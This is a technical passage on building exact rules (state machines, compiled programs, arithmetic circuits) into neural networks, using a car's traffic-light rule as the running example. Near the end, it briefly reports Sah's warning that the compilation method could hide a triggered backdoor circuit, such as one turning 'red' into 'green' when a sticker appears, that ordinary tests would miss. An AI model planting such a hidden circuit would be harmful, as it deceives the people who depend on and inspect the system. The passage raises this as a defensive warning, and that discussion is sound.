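The speed limit in the previous section applies while the light is red, but a passing lorry can hide the light. The layers described so far process each frame separately, so they would lift the limit as soon as the light disappeared. A state machine can record that the light was red, and a network can run one by multiplying a vector by a matrix once per frame.

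### The traffic light in matrix form

The traffic-light machine has three states. In "driving", the light places no limit on the car. In "stopping", the car must keep to the braking limit. In "waiting", the highest permitted speed is zero. For every frame, the machine receives exactly one of four symbols: green, red while the car is moving, red while the car is standing, or no visible light. Amber counts as red. The perception model supplies the colour, and wheel sensors show whether the car is moving.

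The network stores the state as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the current state and a 0 for every other state. "Driving" is [1 0 0], "stopping" is [0 1 0] and "waiting" is [0 0 1]. Each symbol has its own transition matrix, with one row for each possible current state. The table shows the four matrices.

| Current state | Green | Red, moving | Red, standing | No visible light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
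| Driving | 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 |
| Stopping | 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 |
| Waiting | 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |

If q is the state vector and T_s is the matrix for symbol s, the layer computes

q_new = q T_s

Suppose the car is driving when the light turns red. The product is 1 × [0 1 0] + 0 × [0 1 0] + 0 × [0 0 1] = [0 1 0], so the new state is "stopping". The one-hot vector simply picks out the right row. Here are five steps, starting from "driving":

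| Step | Symbol | State before | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red, moving | 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 (stopping) |
| 2 | No visible light | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 (stopping) |
| 3 | Red, standing | 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 (waiting) |
| 4 | No visible light | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 (waiting) |
| 5 | Green | 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 (driving) |

At steps 2 and 4 a lorry hides the light, and the machine keeps its state.

Computers can multiply and add zeros and ones without rounding, so this layer gives the same result with 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. But the arithmetic circuit that Sah put into a language model made occasional errors with 16-bit numbers.

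### One layer for each step

A standard network layer has fixed weights, so it cannot switch to a different matrix for each symbol. Dhayalkar (2025), in *Neural Networks as Universal Finite-State Machines*, solves this by giving the layer one unit for every pair of state and symbol. The layer receives the one-hot state and a one-hot symbol together. The unit for "waiting" and "green" computes

max(0, waiting + green − 1)

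which is 1 if both entries are 1, and 0 otherwise. Engineers call the function max(0, t) a ReLU. With n states and k symbols, the layer has nk of these units, or 12 at the traffic light, and exactly one of them outputs 1. The network then adds up the units that lead to the same state. For example, the entry for "driving" is the sum of four units: three for green, and one for driving with no visible light.

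Dhayalkar stacks one such layer for each symbol and adds an output layer, so a sequence of T symbols needs T + 1 layers. Three seconds of video at 30 frames per second would take 91 layers, and a longer red light would need a deeper network. *A Constructive Framework for Nondeterministic Automata via Time-Shared, Depth-Unrolled Feedforward Networks* (2025) uses the same weights in every layer, so the number of weights does not grow with the length of the sequence. A recurrent layer, which feeds its output back in with the next frame, suits a car better because nobody knows in advance how long the car will wait.

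Dhayalkar shortens the state vector to log₂ n bits, rounded up, by numbering the n states in binary. The network uses threshold units, which output 1 when a weighted sum reaches a set value and 0 otherwise. At 30 frames per second, a rule that an indicator must stay on for three seconds needs about 90 states, which fit in seven bits. However, the network still has to apply the whole transition table.

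Dhayalkar also describes the transitions as linearly separable, meaning that a single weighted sum can determine each entry of the next state, but this is not true of every machine. Dhayalkar's main test case tracks whether a sequence contains an even number of ones. Its next state is "odd" if the current state is odd or the new symbol is a one, but not both, which no single weighted sum can express. The construction still works because the pair units come first.

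The proofs apply to weights set by hand, but Dhayalkar's experiments used networks trained on examples. On the even-number task, the trained networks were always right for sequences of up to seven symbols and 98.2% accurate for sequences of ten. Other networks learned single transitions between binary-coded states. They were perfect with two or four states but only 93.2% accurate with 32, even though the training data contained every possible transition. Correct weights set by hand would have produced no errors. A designer who needs an exact rule should therefore write the transition table into the network's weights and keep those weights fixed during training.

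The construction also requires definite inputs. *Primitive Recursion without Composition* (2026) shows that the difference ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1) exactly reproduces a threshold when t is a whole number. Between 0 and 1, however, it outputs t itself. Dhayalkar's pair units have a similar weakness. Suppose the state is half "driving" and half "waiting", and the symbol is half "green" and half "no visible light". Every relevant unit then computes 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, so the next state vector contains only zeros and the machine is in no state.

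### DeepDFA and uncertain symbols

*DeepDFA* describes a layer of the same name that accepts probabilities. If p_s is the probability of symbol s, the layer computes

q_new = Σ_s p_s (q T_s)

This is the same as multiplying q by a weighted average of the transition matrices. In the half-and-half example, the result is 75% "driving" and 25% "waiting". When one symbol has a probability of 100%, the average is that symbol's matrix, and the layer runs the state machine exactly. Otherwise, the result usually spreads probability over several states, and the designer must decide how probable "driving" has to be before the car may move.

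DeepDFA normally passes its transition table through a softmax so that it can also learn tables from data. At the standard setting, the softmax turns a row of [0 0 1] into [0.21 0.21 0.58]. After three frames in which a waiting car saw no light, the probability of "waiting" would be only 37%. *DeepDFA* notes that a known table can go into the network without the softmax. An exact module has to do this, or make the softmax so steep that its outputs round to zeros and ones.

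Even with the right table, the probabilities can be misleading. *NeSyA* (Manginas, Paliouras and De Raedt, 2024) uses the same kind of update and proves that the probability of a state is the total probability of all the symbol sequences that lead to it, where the probability of a sequence is the product of its probabilities in each frame. In one example, a driver who is tired or faces a blocked road must not be going fast in the next frame. If the network gives "tired or blocked" a probability of 86% in one frame and "fast" 30% in the next, the probability of a violation is 0.86 × 0.30, or about 26%.

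Multiplying in this way assumes that errors in different frames are independent. Suppose a lorry hides the light for two seconds, and in each of the 60 frames the network gives "no visible light" 98% and "green" 2%. The probability of "waiting" falls below that of "driving" after 1.2 seconds and reaches 0.98⁶⁰, or 30%, after two seconds, although no frame showed a green light. The 60 frames show the same lorry, so they provide little more evidence than one.

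*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) reports this effect in a simulated cleaning robot. The robot had to make sure three chores were done before it left the house, and each had a one-in-three chance of being done already. The robot could not tell from outside the kitchen whether they were done. But the update treated every time step as a new one-in-three chance, so after ten steps the estimated probability that a given chore was done had risen to 98%. The robot learned to wander around outside the kitchen until the chores seemed finished.

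The designer could instead pass only the most likely symbol to the machine. Behind the lorry, that symbol would always be "no visible light", and the car would correctly keep waiting. This method failed in another of Li and colleagues' tests. A simulated vehicle had to fetch a package from beyond a traffic light, but its camera pointed forwards, so it could not see the light when reversing. The chance of red was usually below 50%, so the most likely symbol was "has not run a red light", and the vehicle learned to reverse through the junction whatever the light's colour. When the machine received probabilities instead, the vehicle faced the light and waited for green.

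Li and colleagues got their best results with a network that estimates the machine's state from everything the agent has observed so far. This network can learn that repeated views of the same scene add little evidence. However, the state comes from a learned estimate instead of the transition table, so the update is not exact.

### How well the networks performed

Most experiments with these layers test whether a known state machine helps a network learn, not whether a car obeys a rule. In one experiment from *DeepDFA*, the network received sequences of images of handwritten zeros and ones. The training labels showed only whether each sequence obeyed a rule about the order of the digits, so the network had to learn to tell the digits apart without labels for individual images. The training sequences had up to five images and the test sequences had 10 or 15. Averaged over 20 rules, DeepDFA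 was more accurate than three purely neural networks and slightly more accurate than NeSyA. The averages include only the seven runs out of ten with the best training accuracy.

Manginas and colleagues ran a similar test with images of symbols such as "tired" and "blocked", and compared NeSyA with a method based on fuzzy logic. On sequences of 30 images, NeSyA scored 100%, 94% and 97% on three rules, while the fuzzy method scored 98%, 55% and 50%. Guessing would give 50%.

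Both methods were also tested on surveillance videos of pairs of people. The task was to label each frame as "meeting", "moving together" or neither. A network recognised what each person was doing, such as walking or standing still, and a three-state machine turned this into the label. The neural baselines had to learn how these activities relate to the labels. The table gives each method's best average F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false labels and has a maximum of 1.

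| Method | F1 score | Standard deviation | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDFA | 0.85 | 0.11 | 259,000 |
| NeSyA | 0.85 | 0.20 | 259,000 |
| Transformer | 0.78 | 0.14 | 2,660,000 |
| LSTM, a recurrent network | 0.56 | 0.21 | 400,000 |

The lead over the transformer is uncertain because there were only three test videos and scores varied widely between runs. Manginas and colleagues also generated the correct labels with the same state machine they built into NeSyA, and *DeepDFA* follows their setup, so the machine was guaranteed to match the labels. The result shows that a correct rule can replace many trained weights, but a real traffic rule may not fit the scene perfectly.

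*DeepDFA* also reports a policy-learning experiment in which an agent had to visit items in a grid world in the right order and sometimes avoid lava. The agent knew the state machine for its task but had to learn from its rewards what the items looked like. The baselines included a recurrent network without the state machine and an agent with both the machine and perfect recognition of the items. When agents received rewards for partial progress, the one with perfect recognition always reached the maximum score of 100, DeepDFA came close, and the recurrent network did worse.

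With a reward only at the end of the task, even the agent with perfect recognition reached 70 to 80 on tasks without lava, and DeepDFA did only slightly better than the recurrent network. On tasks with lava, both agents that had the machine ended up at about zero because they avoided the lava but did not finish the task. The machine affected only the rewards and the agent's knowledge of its progress. It never blocked a move, so the agent was not guaranteed to avoid lava.

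### How errors build up over time

A rule with memory depends on many frames, and each one is another opportunity for error. Suppose the camera records 30 frames per second and the network gives a wrong symbol in 1% of them, independently. In three seconds there are 90 frames, so the chance of at least one wrong symbol is

1 − 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 60%

Of these errors, only a false green releases a waiting car. If the network wrongly outputs "no visible light", for example, the state does not change. If one error in ten is a false green, the chance of at least one false green in three seconds is about 9%.

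A report of a rare event is also less reliable than the network's overall accuracy. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) give the example of a grid with 108 squares, two of which contain a coffee machine. A sensor gives the right answer 99% of the time, whether or not there is a coffee machine. When it reports one, it is right only 65% of the time, because so many empty squares can produce a false alarm. The same problem arises when a network watches for a red light to turn green, which happens only once per red light. If the network misreads 1% of red frames as green, a 30-second red light filmed at 30 frames per second produces nine false greens on average before the real one.

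A simple defence is to require five green frames in a row. This is still a state machine, with four extra states to count green frames while the car waits. Any other symbol resets the count to zero. If false greens are independent and occur in 1% of frames, the chance that five in a row release the car within three seconds is less than one in 100 million.

Five frames take 0.17 seconds. This delay hardly matters when the car is stopped, but a car moving at 15 metres per second travels another 2.5 metres if it waits for five red frames before braking. The designer has to add this time to the braking delay. With the previous section's figures, the highest speed from which the car can stop within 30 metres falls from 16.2 to 15.4 metres per second. Accepting red immediately and requiring confirmation only for green is safer, although a single false red can then make the car brake.

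The defence works much less well when errors persist. Suppose the network still gives a false green in 1% of frames, but each false green has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, perhaps because of low sun on the lens. The chance of any false green in three seconds falls from 60% to about 10%, because the errors come in clusters. But about two-thirds of the clusters last at least five frames, so the chance of releasing the car is about 6%. Requiring ten frames would still let through 39% of the clusters.

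Research on perception errors supports this concern. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) describes a monitor that checks whether objects move plausibly from frame to frame. In one test it caught over 95% of brief position errors larger than 0.4 metres, but was less effective when errors occurred so often that they lasted for several frames. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle. Once the car detected the vehicle about 75% of the time, more frequent detection no longer reduced collisions, and the length of the gaps between detections mattered much more.

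A single error rate per frame is therefore a poor basis for a safety estimate. *The missing link* (2021) proposes a separate calculation for each driving condition, because rain, for example, can change how errors in successive frames are related. In its example, repeated errors in locating an oncoming vehicle lead to a wrong speed estimate, and then to a dangerous left turn. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) instead scores errors by their consequences, such as the total speed a car loses because of a persistent phantom object. On two public driving datasets, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below its thresholds for a critical error.

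### Wrong states and when to reset them

A wrong state can outlast the error that caused it. Suppose the original three-state machine receives one false green just before a lorry hides the light. It changes to "driving" and stays there for as long as the lorry blocks the view, even if every later symbol is correct.

The transition matrices determine how long such a mistake can last. In the matrix for green, all the rows are the same, so the next state does not depend on the current one. A correct green symbol therefore erases any earlier mistake, and so does a correct "red, standing". The matrix for "no visible light" leaves every state unchanged. The machine needs this matrix to remember a red light, so it can also remember a mistake.

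Some state machines have states with no way out, such as "has run a red light". Li and colleagues prove that these states can also cause problems when the machine uses probabilities. If the machine assigns such a state a probability of 50%, later evidence that the event never happened cannot lower it, because no transition leads back.

The designer can add resets but must choose them carefully. A time limit that changes "waiting" to "driving" after a minute would free a car that failed to detect the green light, but it would also send a car through a red light that lasted longer than a minute. A safer time limit changes "driving" to "stopping" if the car is close to a junction and has not detected its light for, say, two seconds, though this causes unnecessary braking when the view is blocked.

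The machine also needs a reset once the car has left the junction. Without one, it would stay in "stopping" or "waiting" if, for example, a police officer waved the car through a red light. A map and the car's position can provide the symbol "past the junction", with a matrix that sends every state to "driving". If the estimated position is 20 metres too far forward, this reset could release the car while it is still at the line.

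The system must also decide which light a state belongs to. If the car is waiting to turn left and the network detects a green light for traffic going straight on, the machine receives "green" and lets the car go. Keeping a separate state vector for each light prevents the states from mixing. Ten lights need only ten vectors of three numbers, whereas a single machine for all ten would need 3¹⁰, or 59,049, states.

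Separate vectors require a tracker, a program that matches each light in one frame with the same light in the next. *Failing to Learn* (2017) reports that object detectors often lose an object between frames even when little has moved, while trackers can often follow it despite significant obstruction. But if the tracker loses a red light behind a lorry and treats it as a new light when it reappears, the new state vector starts with no record of the red light. New vectors near a junction should therefore start in "stopping". Linking each state to the light's position on a map also helps, as long as the map is up to date.

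The same problem arises with vehicles. At a junction where drivers go in order of arrival, the car has to remember which vehicles arrived before it. If the tracker swaps two of them, each state machine still follows its table exactly, but with the wrong vehicle's history.

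## Programs compiled into network weights

The traffic-light table has only 12 combinations of state and symbol, so a designer can write it into a network's weights by hand. Longer rules call for a compiler. Some compilers turn a program into a code module, which is fixed software that the network runs as one of its steps. Others produce compiled weights, so that the multiplications and additions in ordinary layers carry out the program.

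A code module can use any operation the computer offers, such as a square root or a comparison, but it needs software that can run the code alongside the network. Compiled weights run wherever the network runs, because they are more numbers in the same file. But the compiler has to build every operation from the ones the layers already perform, which makes rounding a much bigger concern.

### Code that runs inside the network

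Sheneman (2026), in *The Neural Compiler*, describes a compiler that produces code modules for PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks. Its input is a formula in the syntax of the programming language Scheme, which puts each operation before its inputs. The speed rule from the junction, "the smaller of v and √(2ad)", becomes

`(min v (sqrt (* 2 (* a d))))`

The compiler processes it in four steps.

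1. Turn the text into a tree that shows which operation feeds into which.
2. Give every intermediate result a name, so that each line contains one operation: t₁ = a × d, t₂ = 2 × t₁, t₃ = √t₂, t₄ = min(v, t₃).
3. Where a function ends by calling itself, replace the call with a loop.
4. Arrange the operations so that every input is ready when an operation needs it, and store them as a fixed list of instructions.

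This takes at most 150 microseconds. The language has 51 operations, including ones for vectors, matrices and conditions. Training cannot change the finished module, but gradients still pass through it to the preceding network.

Sheneman proves that the module gives the same output as the program for every input in the program's "safe domain", where no step divides by zero or takes the square root of a negative number or the logarithm of a non-positive number. The proof goes through the instructions in order and shows that each one performs the operation named in the program on values that earlier instructions computed correctly. The program and the module both use PyTorch's arithmetic, so the theorem allows for rounding as long as they round in the same way.

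If the car stops half a metre past the line and the network outputs d = −0.5, the input is outside the formula's safe domain. The formula then takes the square root of a negative number, and PyTorch returns "not a number" instead of a speed. Replacing d with max(0, d) prevents this and sets the speed limit to zero.

A second result concerns chains of modules. Suppose a learned network imitates each module in a chain of k. Let ε_i be the largest error of imitation i, and let L_j be the most by which module j can magnify a difference in its input. Then

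total error ≤ Σ_i ε_i × L_(i+1) × … × L_k

For compiled modules every ε_i is zero, so the chain adds no approximation error at any length. To test this, Sheneman trained small networks to imitate eight simple operations on inputs between −2 and 2. The trained chain for "square, add one, cube" had a mean squared error of about 1,400 on that range and 5.9 billion on a range four times as wide. The longest trained chain had six operations, but its errors on the two ranges were only 1.3 and 1.8, because a sine near the end kept the result small. The error therefore depends more on which operations follow than on how many. The compiled chains had no error on either range.

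The same bound applies to perception errors. At 30 metres and gentle braking, the formula √(2ad) multiplies distance errors by about 0.22, so overestimating the distance by one metre raises the speed limit by about 0.22 metres per second.

For single equations, the compiled modules gave numerically identical results to versions that Sheneman wrote directly in PyTorch, so the compiler adds no accuracy in those cases. The large improvements in the paper come from using an exact formula, whether compiled or handwritten. In a test on heat flow, both exact versions recovered the material's heat constant with an error of 0.00%, while a network that had the physics only as a penalty had an error of 93%. Sheneman used standard settings for that network and notes that tuning might improve it.

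The compiler makes modules easy to combine. An engineer can change a rule, or chain it with another, by editing a line of text. This could help a manufacturer that needs slightly different traffic rules for dozens of countries. Hand-written functions can also be chained, and Sheneman's had zero error too, so the compiler's advantage is less work and fewer chances for mistakes.

### Logic from sums and ReLUs

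An ordinary layer computes only weighted sums and a simple function such as the ReLU, max(0, t), so compiled weights cannot call a function such as "min". These two operations are enough for logic and basic arithmetic. In the table, a and b are either 0 or 1, and n and θ are whole numbers.

| Operation | Formula |
|---|---|
| not a | 1 − a |
| a and b | max(0, a + b − 1) |
| a or b | a + b − max(0, a + b − 1) |
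| exactly one of a and b | a + b − 2 × max(0, a + b − 1) |
| n is at least θ | max(0, n − θ + 1) − max(0, n − θ) |
| the smaller of x and y | x − max(0, x − y) |

The state-machine layer used the formula for "and" to combine a state with a symbol. The threshold formula can count votes. Suppose the car should treat a light as red if at least three of the last five frames show red, and let n be the number of red frames. With n = 2, both terms are zero, so the result is 0. With n = 3 the result is 1 − 0 = 1, and with n = 5 it is 3 − 2 = 1. The formula in the last row enforces the speed limit. For an output of 15 and a limit of 13.4, it gives 15 − 1.6 = 13.4.

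A compiler breaks a program down into formulas and assigns each one to units in the network. The output of one formula becomes an input to another in a later layer, so a program with many dependent steps needs many layers or a network that runs repeatedly.

### Processors built from transformer layers

Most recent compilers target the transformer, which holds a list of vectors, one for each position in its input. In a language model, each position holds a token, which is a word or part of a word. Each layer normally has a feed-forward part and an attention part. The feed-forward part performs logic and arithmetic like that in the table on each vector separately. Attention moves information between positions. It computes a matching score between each position and each of the others, the softmax turns the scores into weights, and each position receives a weighted average of the others' contents.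 If one score is far above the rest, the result is practically a copy of that position's content, so attention can look up a value in memory.

A person can set these weights by hand. The forum post *Hard-Coding Neural Computation* describes a hand-written transformer that translates about 150 sentences from English into French. Its author found the process similar to programming, but harder. RASP, a programming language from 2021, made such work more systematic by describing a transformer's computation as a program, and Tracr later compiled RASP programs into weights. Each Tracr network is built from scratch to run one program and can do nothing else. Sah adds that these networks lack the normalisation steps of current language models, so the method does not transfer directly to those models.

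Later projects compiled a whole processor, so that one set of weights can run many programs. The WebAssembly interpreter that Tzamos described for Percepta receives its program as input tokens and executes it by writing a growing record of its steps. *Loom* keeps the program, its data and the address of the next instruction in a fixed-size table, and each pass through its eight layers executes one instruction. Attention fetches the instruction and the numbers it needs. Feed-forward layers identify the instruction, compute the result and select the next address. Attention also writes the result back to memory.

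The lookup compares addresses. In the standard version, an address has ten bits, each of which *Loom* stores as +1 or −1. Multiplying two addresses bit by bit and adding up the products gives 10 if they are the same and at most 8 if they differ. The softmax magnifies this gap so much that an address with one wrong bit gets about two billionths of the weight of the correct one. The last layer removes the remaining small errors by rounding every memory value within 0.1 of +1 or −1 to exactly that number.

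A single ReLU identifies each instruction. It adds the bits that should be +1, subtracts those that should be −1, and then subtracts 9.5. The result is 0.5 if all ten bits match and negative otherwise, in which case the ReLU outputs zero. All 22 instructions share one subtraction circuit. For example, the network adds a number by subtracting its negative, and copies a number by subtracting zero from it.

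*Loom* checked its subtraction circuit on all 65,536 pairs of eight-bit numbers, and the system passed 111 tests of instructions and complete programs. Its compiler accepts a subset of the C language, and the demonstrations include a Sudoku solver and the game Snake.

Number range and execution time would both be limits in a car. A signed eight-bit number covers only −128 to 127. At 13 metres per second, v² is 169, which is stored as −87, so a check that v² is at most 100 would wrongly pass. Wider numbers solve this but need a larger network. Each instruction takes about 10 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, so a rule with 20 instructions would take 0.2 seconds, or six frames of video. Some inputs also give results with no defined meaning. If a program searches memory for a value that occurs twice, attention returns a blend of the two addresses, so a program that looks up traffic lights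 by number would have to make sure that no number appears twice.

In *Modular Neural Computer*, Leon (2026) builds a machine with external memory that can process lists of different lengths. At each step, a control network selects which memory cells to read and write and sends a 1 to one of several small modules and a 0 to the others. All the modules receive the same three numbers from memory, but those sent a 0 output zero, so the sum of the outputs is the active module's result. To find the smallest number in a list, one module stores the first entry, another repeatedly keeps the smaller of the stored number and the next entry, and a third ends the process. Such a program could find the nearest obstacle however many a perception model detects. Leon reports that a trained network with external memory learned the same task on short lists but was unreliable on much longer ones. The paper's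 other programs sort a list and search for a path in one fixed problem.

A rule takes far more computation to run as a program on a compiled processor than when it is compiled directly into the weights. *LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) compares the two approaches. An earlier project, QwenPU, compiled a processor into a language model and ran a small story-writing network on it as a program, which took about 25,000 passes through the model per character. Chawla and Dhiman trained a different story-writing network from units that output only 0 or 1, and compiled each of its hidden layers directly with the threshold formula. Their version needs one pass per character.

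In tests of 300 characters, the compiled network produced exactly the same text as a separate integer version of it. But its highest-scoring next character was right only 76% of the time, and it predicted stories less well than the network that QwenPU ran. A learned traffic light detector could also be compiled, but the compiled version would make exactly the same mistakes as the original. The compiled model also takes up 18.1 gigabytes, while the 0.8 billion weights of the language model it extends need only about 1.6 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

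### Arithmetic inside a language model

*Loom* and Leon's machine are standalone systems. For a perception model, the more relevant problem is adding an exact circuit to a network that has already learned something else, without damaging either. Sah did this with two language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B.

Granite and Qwen each represent a token with 2,560 numbers. Sah appends extra numbers to this vector for the circuits, 1,140 in Granite and 2,555 in Qwen. All weights between the original numbers and the added ones are zero, so neither set can change the other. Sah also tried making room for the circuits within the original 2,560 numbers. Clearing just 48 of them disturbed the models' predictions at least 43 times as much as adding the full circuit, because all 2,560 already carried some information.

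The two parts still affect each other through normalisation. Before most steps, these models divide the whole vector by its typical size, the square root of the average of its squared entries. This size can vary by a factor of more than 250 between tokens and layers. Suppose a circuit uses 1 for "true" and a threshold of 0.5. If this size is 4, normalisation turns the 1 into 0.25, which is below the threshold and so counts as "false".

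Sah solves this by adding an extra entry that starts as 1. Normalisation divides this reference by the same amount as every other entry, so the ratio between a value and the reference stays the same. If a value of 1 and the reference both shrink to 0.25, for example, their ratio is still 1. The models' layers cannot divide, so Sah approximates the ratio by adding up many units whose weights cover a wide range of scales. The approximation itself has a relative error of less than one part in 100,000. Sah also proves that one feed-forward layer of the type used in these models cannot reliably produce a 0 or 1 at every scale, so each threshold takes two layers.

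The added entries also change the average that normalisation uses for the learned part. Sah corrects for this by multiplying the learned normalisation weights by a constant (about 0.83 for Granite). Without the correction, accuracy on a set of science questions fell by 19 percentage points for Granite and 54 for Qwen. With it, both models stayed within half a percentage point of their original accuracy over 4,392 questions.

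The main test had 1,200 additions, subtractions and multiplications with numbers of up to six digits. Qwen's circuit answered all of them correctly. Granite's answered 99.17% correctly, and 100% when run at 32-bit precision. After fine-tuning on 12,800 worked examples, the same models scored 42.2% (Granite) and 61.7% (Qwen).

The models' written answers were slightly worse than the circuits' results. After writing the last digit, the circuit switches off and the language model continues the text. On "10 + −8 =", the circuit correctly wrote 2, and Qwen then added a zero to make 20. Counting only complete correct numbers, Granite scored 97.08% and Qwen 99.50%. In a perception model, therefore, no learned layer should be able to change a safety rule's output, so the rule should come last or send its output straight to the controller.

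A circuit must also stay off when it doesn't apply. Sah's arithmetic circuits stay off for decimals, longer numbers and calculations with several operations. In tests with 11,134 texts outside the circuits' scope, including news articles, computer code and misleading near-matches, neither the arithmetic nor the logic circuits ever switched on. This depends on explicit checks, without which Granite's arithmetic circuit switched on for 27% of the texts in a smaller test.

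Logical formulas are closer to safety rules than multiplication is. Sah compiled a circuit that evaluates expressions with three true-or-false inputs, such as "True AND NOT False OR True". Sah tested all 576 such formulas in three formats each, and both models answered all 1,728 cases correctly. Another circuit took five inputs and determined whether most were true and whether the number of true inputs was odd. It was right in all 64 tests.

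A three-input formula needs only a handful of ReLUs on its own. Inside Granite, the circuit took 296 added dimensions and about 440,000 non-zero weights, largely because it has to find the inputs in a line of text and undo the normalisation at every step.

Sah also warns that the same method could hide a harmful circuit. The circuit would involve fewer than 0.06% of a model's weights and have no effect until its trigger appears, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it. In a perception model, a hidden circuit could change "red" to "green" when a particular sticker is visible. A manufacturer that gets its network from someone else would need to inspect its weights as well as its behaviour.

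### How rounding can change a rule's answer

Computers store numbers with a limited number of significant binary digits. The 32-bit format FP32 has 24, or about seven decimal digits. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, has only eight, so it can represent every whole number up to 256 but not 257. A state machine that counts video frames in BF16 would stop at 256, because 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. A ten-second timer at 30 frames per second would therefore never reach 300. FP32 has the same problem, but only above 16,777,216. Chawla and Dhiman designed their network's sums so that the compiler never needs a whole number outside the range −256 to 256.

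A circuit can give exact answers even if its intermediate values are slightly wrong, as long as every threshold is far enough from the values it separates. In written multiplication, for example, a column that adds up to 29 leaves 9 in the result and carries 2. Sah's circuit finds the carry by counting the thresholds (9.5, 19.5, 29.5 and so on) below the total. An error of less than 0.5 cannot change the count, but if the total comes out as 29.6, the circuit carries 3 instead of 2.

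Sah calculated the largest error that the approximation of the ratio and all the rounding could produce. This maximum grows in proportion to the total, so the table gives it for a total of 81, the largest that Sah's analysis of the carries covers. TF32 is a format on Nvidia chips that is more precise than one of the other two formats and less precise than the other. The last column comes from a simulation in which a circuit divided 10,000 pairs of numbers of up to six digits.

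| Format | Largest possible error at 81 | Totals with a guaranteed carry | Correct divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.15 | All up to 81 | 100% |
| TF32 | 0.31 | All up to 133 | 73.9% |
| BF16 | 1.43 | Only up to 28 | 56.1% |

In FP32 the error is always below 0.5, so the carries are right for every input in the circuit's range, not just for the 1,200 test problems. In BF16 the error bound is above 0.5, so wrong carries can't be ruled out. Qwen's circuit made no errors in BF16 during testing, but that doesn't guarantee it is correct on other inputs. BF16 did cause errors in Granite, where Sah traced five wrong multiplications to carries that were off by one. All five were correct in FP32.

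One wrong carry can have a large effect. For −348 × 29, Granite's circuit gave −9,082 instead of −10,092. In a purely numerical rule, a small rounding error usually changes the output only slightly. BF16 rounds the speed limit of 13.416 metres per second to 13.4375, which would make the car stop about nine centimetres too late. If a rule includes a threshold, the same small error can change the answer from yes to no.

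Distances, unlike column totals, can fall arbitrarily close to the threshold. Suppose a rule requires braking when the car's stopping distance exceeds the distance it has left, and the car needs 30.05 metres to stop but has only 30. BF16 can represent 30 and 30.125 but nothing in between, so 30.05 is rounded to 30 and the rule does not trigger braking. The designer should therefore move the threshold to the safe side by more than the largest rounding error. A quarter of a metre would cover the rounding of this one number, and it is small compared with the margins needed for perception errors.

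Rounding also depends on the order of additions. In Sah's FP32 example, adding 1 to 16,777,216 a hundred times and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0 instead of 100, because each 1 is lost in the rounding. Graphics cards add numbers in different orders depending on the chip and the software. In the unmodified Granite, processing eight questions at a time instead of one changed the result for one of 60 maths questions. A guarantee for compiled weights therefore has to cover every order of addition that the hardware may use.

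Engineers often save memory and time by quantising a finished network, a stronger form of rounding that stores its weights as integers of eight or even four bits. Learned networks usually tolerate this well, but Sah's circuits do not, because it rounds their very small weights to zero. In a test, this produced errors of 37.4 with eight bits and 81.0 with four. Quantising only the learned weights and keeping the circuit in FP32 avoided the problem. Qwen's arithmetic accuracy stayed at 100%, and Granite got the five difficult multiplications right.

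Other routine changes can break a circuit. Sah uses a weight of about two million to switch off inactive parts. The largest number in FP16, another 16-bit format, is 65,504, so converting to FP16 makes the weight infinite and the circuit outputs "not a number". Limiting the weight to 4,096 fixes this. An engineer preparing a network for a car's computer may convert its format without knowing that it contains an exact circuit, so the conversion software should exclude the circuit's weights and repeat the tests afterwards.

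### No demonstration with a camera

None of these papers puts a compiled rule into a model that processes camera images. Sheneman works with physical formulas, Leon and *Loom* with stand-alone programs, and Sah and Chawla and Dhiman with text. *Loom* proposes embedding state machines, decision trees and constraint checks in a perception model's attention layers, so that traffic rules and pedestrian zones don't depend on learned approximations, but it doesn't build such a model.

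Sah's experience with a third language model, Google's Gemma 4, suggests that a logic circuit would need to be adjusted to fit a camera model's layers. When Sah placed the circuit's lookups in Gemma layers that reuse stored values from earlier layers, it was right only 47.9% of the time and switched on for 30 of 60 texts where it should have stayed off. After Sah moved the lookups to other layers and adjusted the circuit to Gemma's additional scaling steps, it got all 64 test cases right.

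Camera images also bring a difficulty that text avoids. Sah's circuit receives "7" or "True" as a definite token, but in a perception model, compiled weights would first have to turn the probability p of a red light into a 0 or a 1, for example with a threshold of 50%. Sums and ReLUs cannot jump, so the closest a designer can get is a steep ramp such as

max(0, 100(p − 0.5)) − max(0, 100(p − 0.5) − 1)

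This gives 0 up to 50% and 1 from 51%, but at 50.4% it gives 0.4. A steeper ramp makes such intermediate values rarer but magnifies rounding errors in p.

A code module does not have this problem, because it can compare p with 0.5 and output exactly 0 or 1. This makes it the simpler choice for a rule at the output of a perception model. Compiled weights are more useful where the rule has to sit between learned layers, or where the computer accepts a file of weights but no additional code. Sah gives the second case as a main reason for using compiled weights.

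## Training a network around a fixed rule

A designer can attach an exact module to a finished network, or train the two together so that the network learns symbols that lead to the right actions. Training them together with gradient descent requires passing gradients through the module, but many exact rules provide no useful gradient.

### Where the gradient disappears

Suppose a module outputs "stop" when the probability p of a red light is above 50%, and "go" otherwise. The light is red, but the network gives p = 30%, so the module wrongly outputs "go". Raising p to 31% or even 49% doesn't change the output. A small change in the weights therefore leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient is zero and training does not update the weights. At exactly 50% the output jumps, and the gradient does not exist. A state machine's table has the same problem, because the next state stays the same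 until the input becomes a different symbol. Sheneman's compiled modules pass on the correct gradient of a formula, but for a threshold that gradient is zero.

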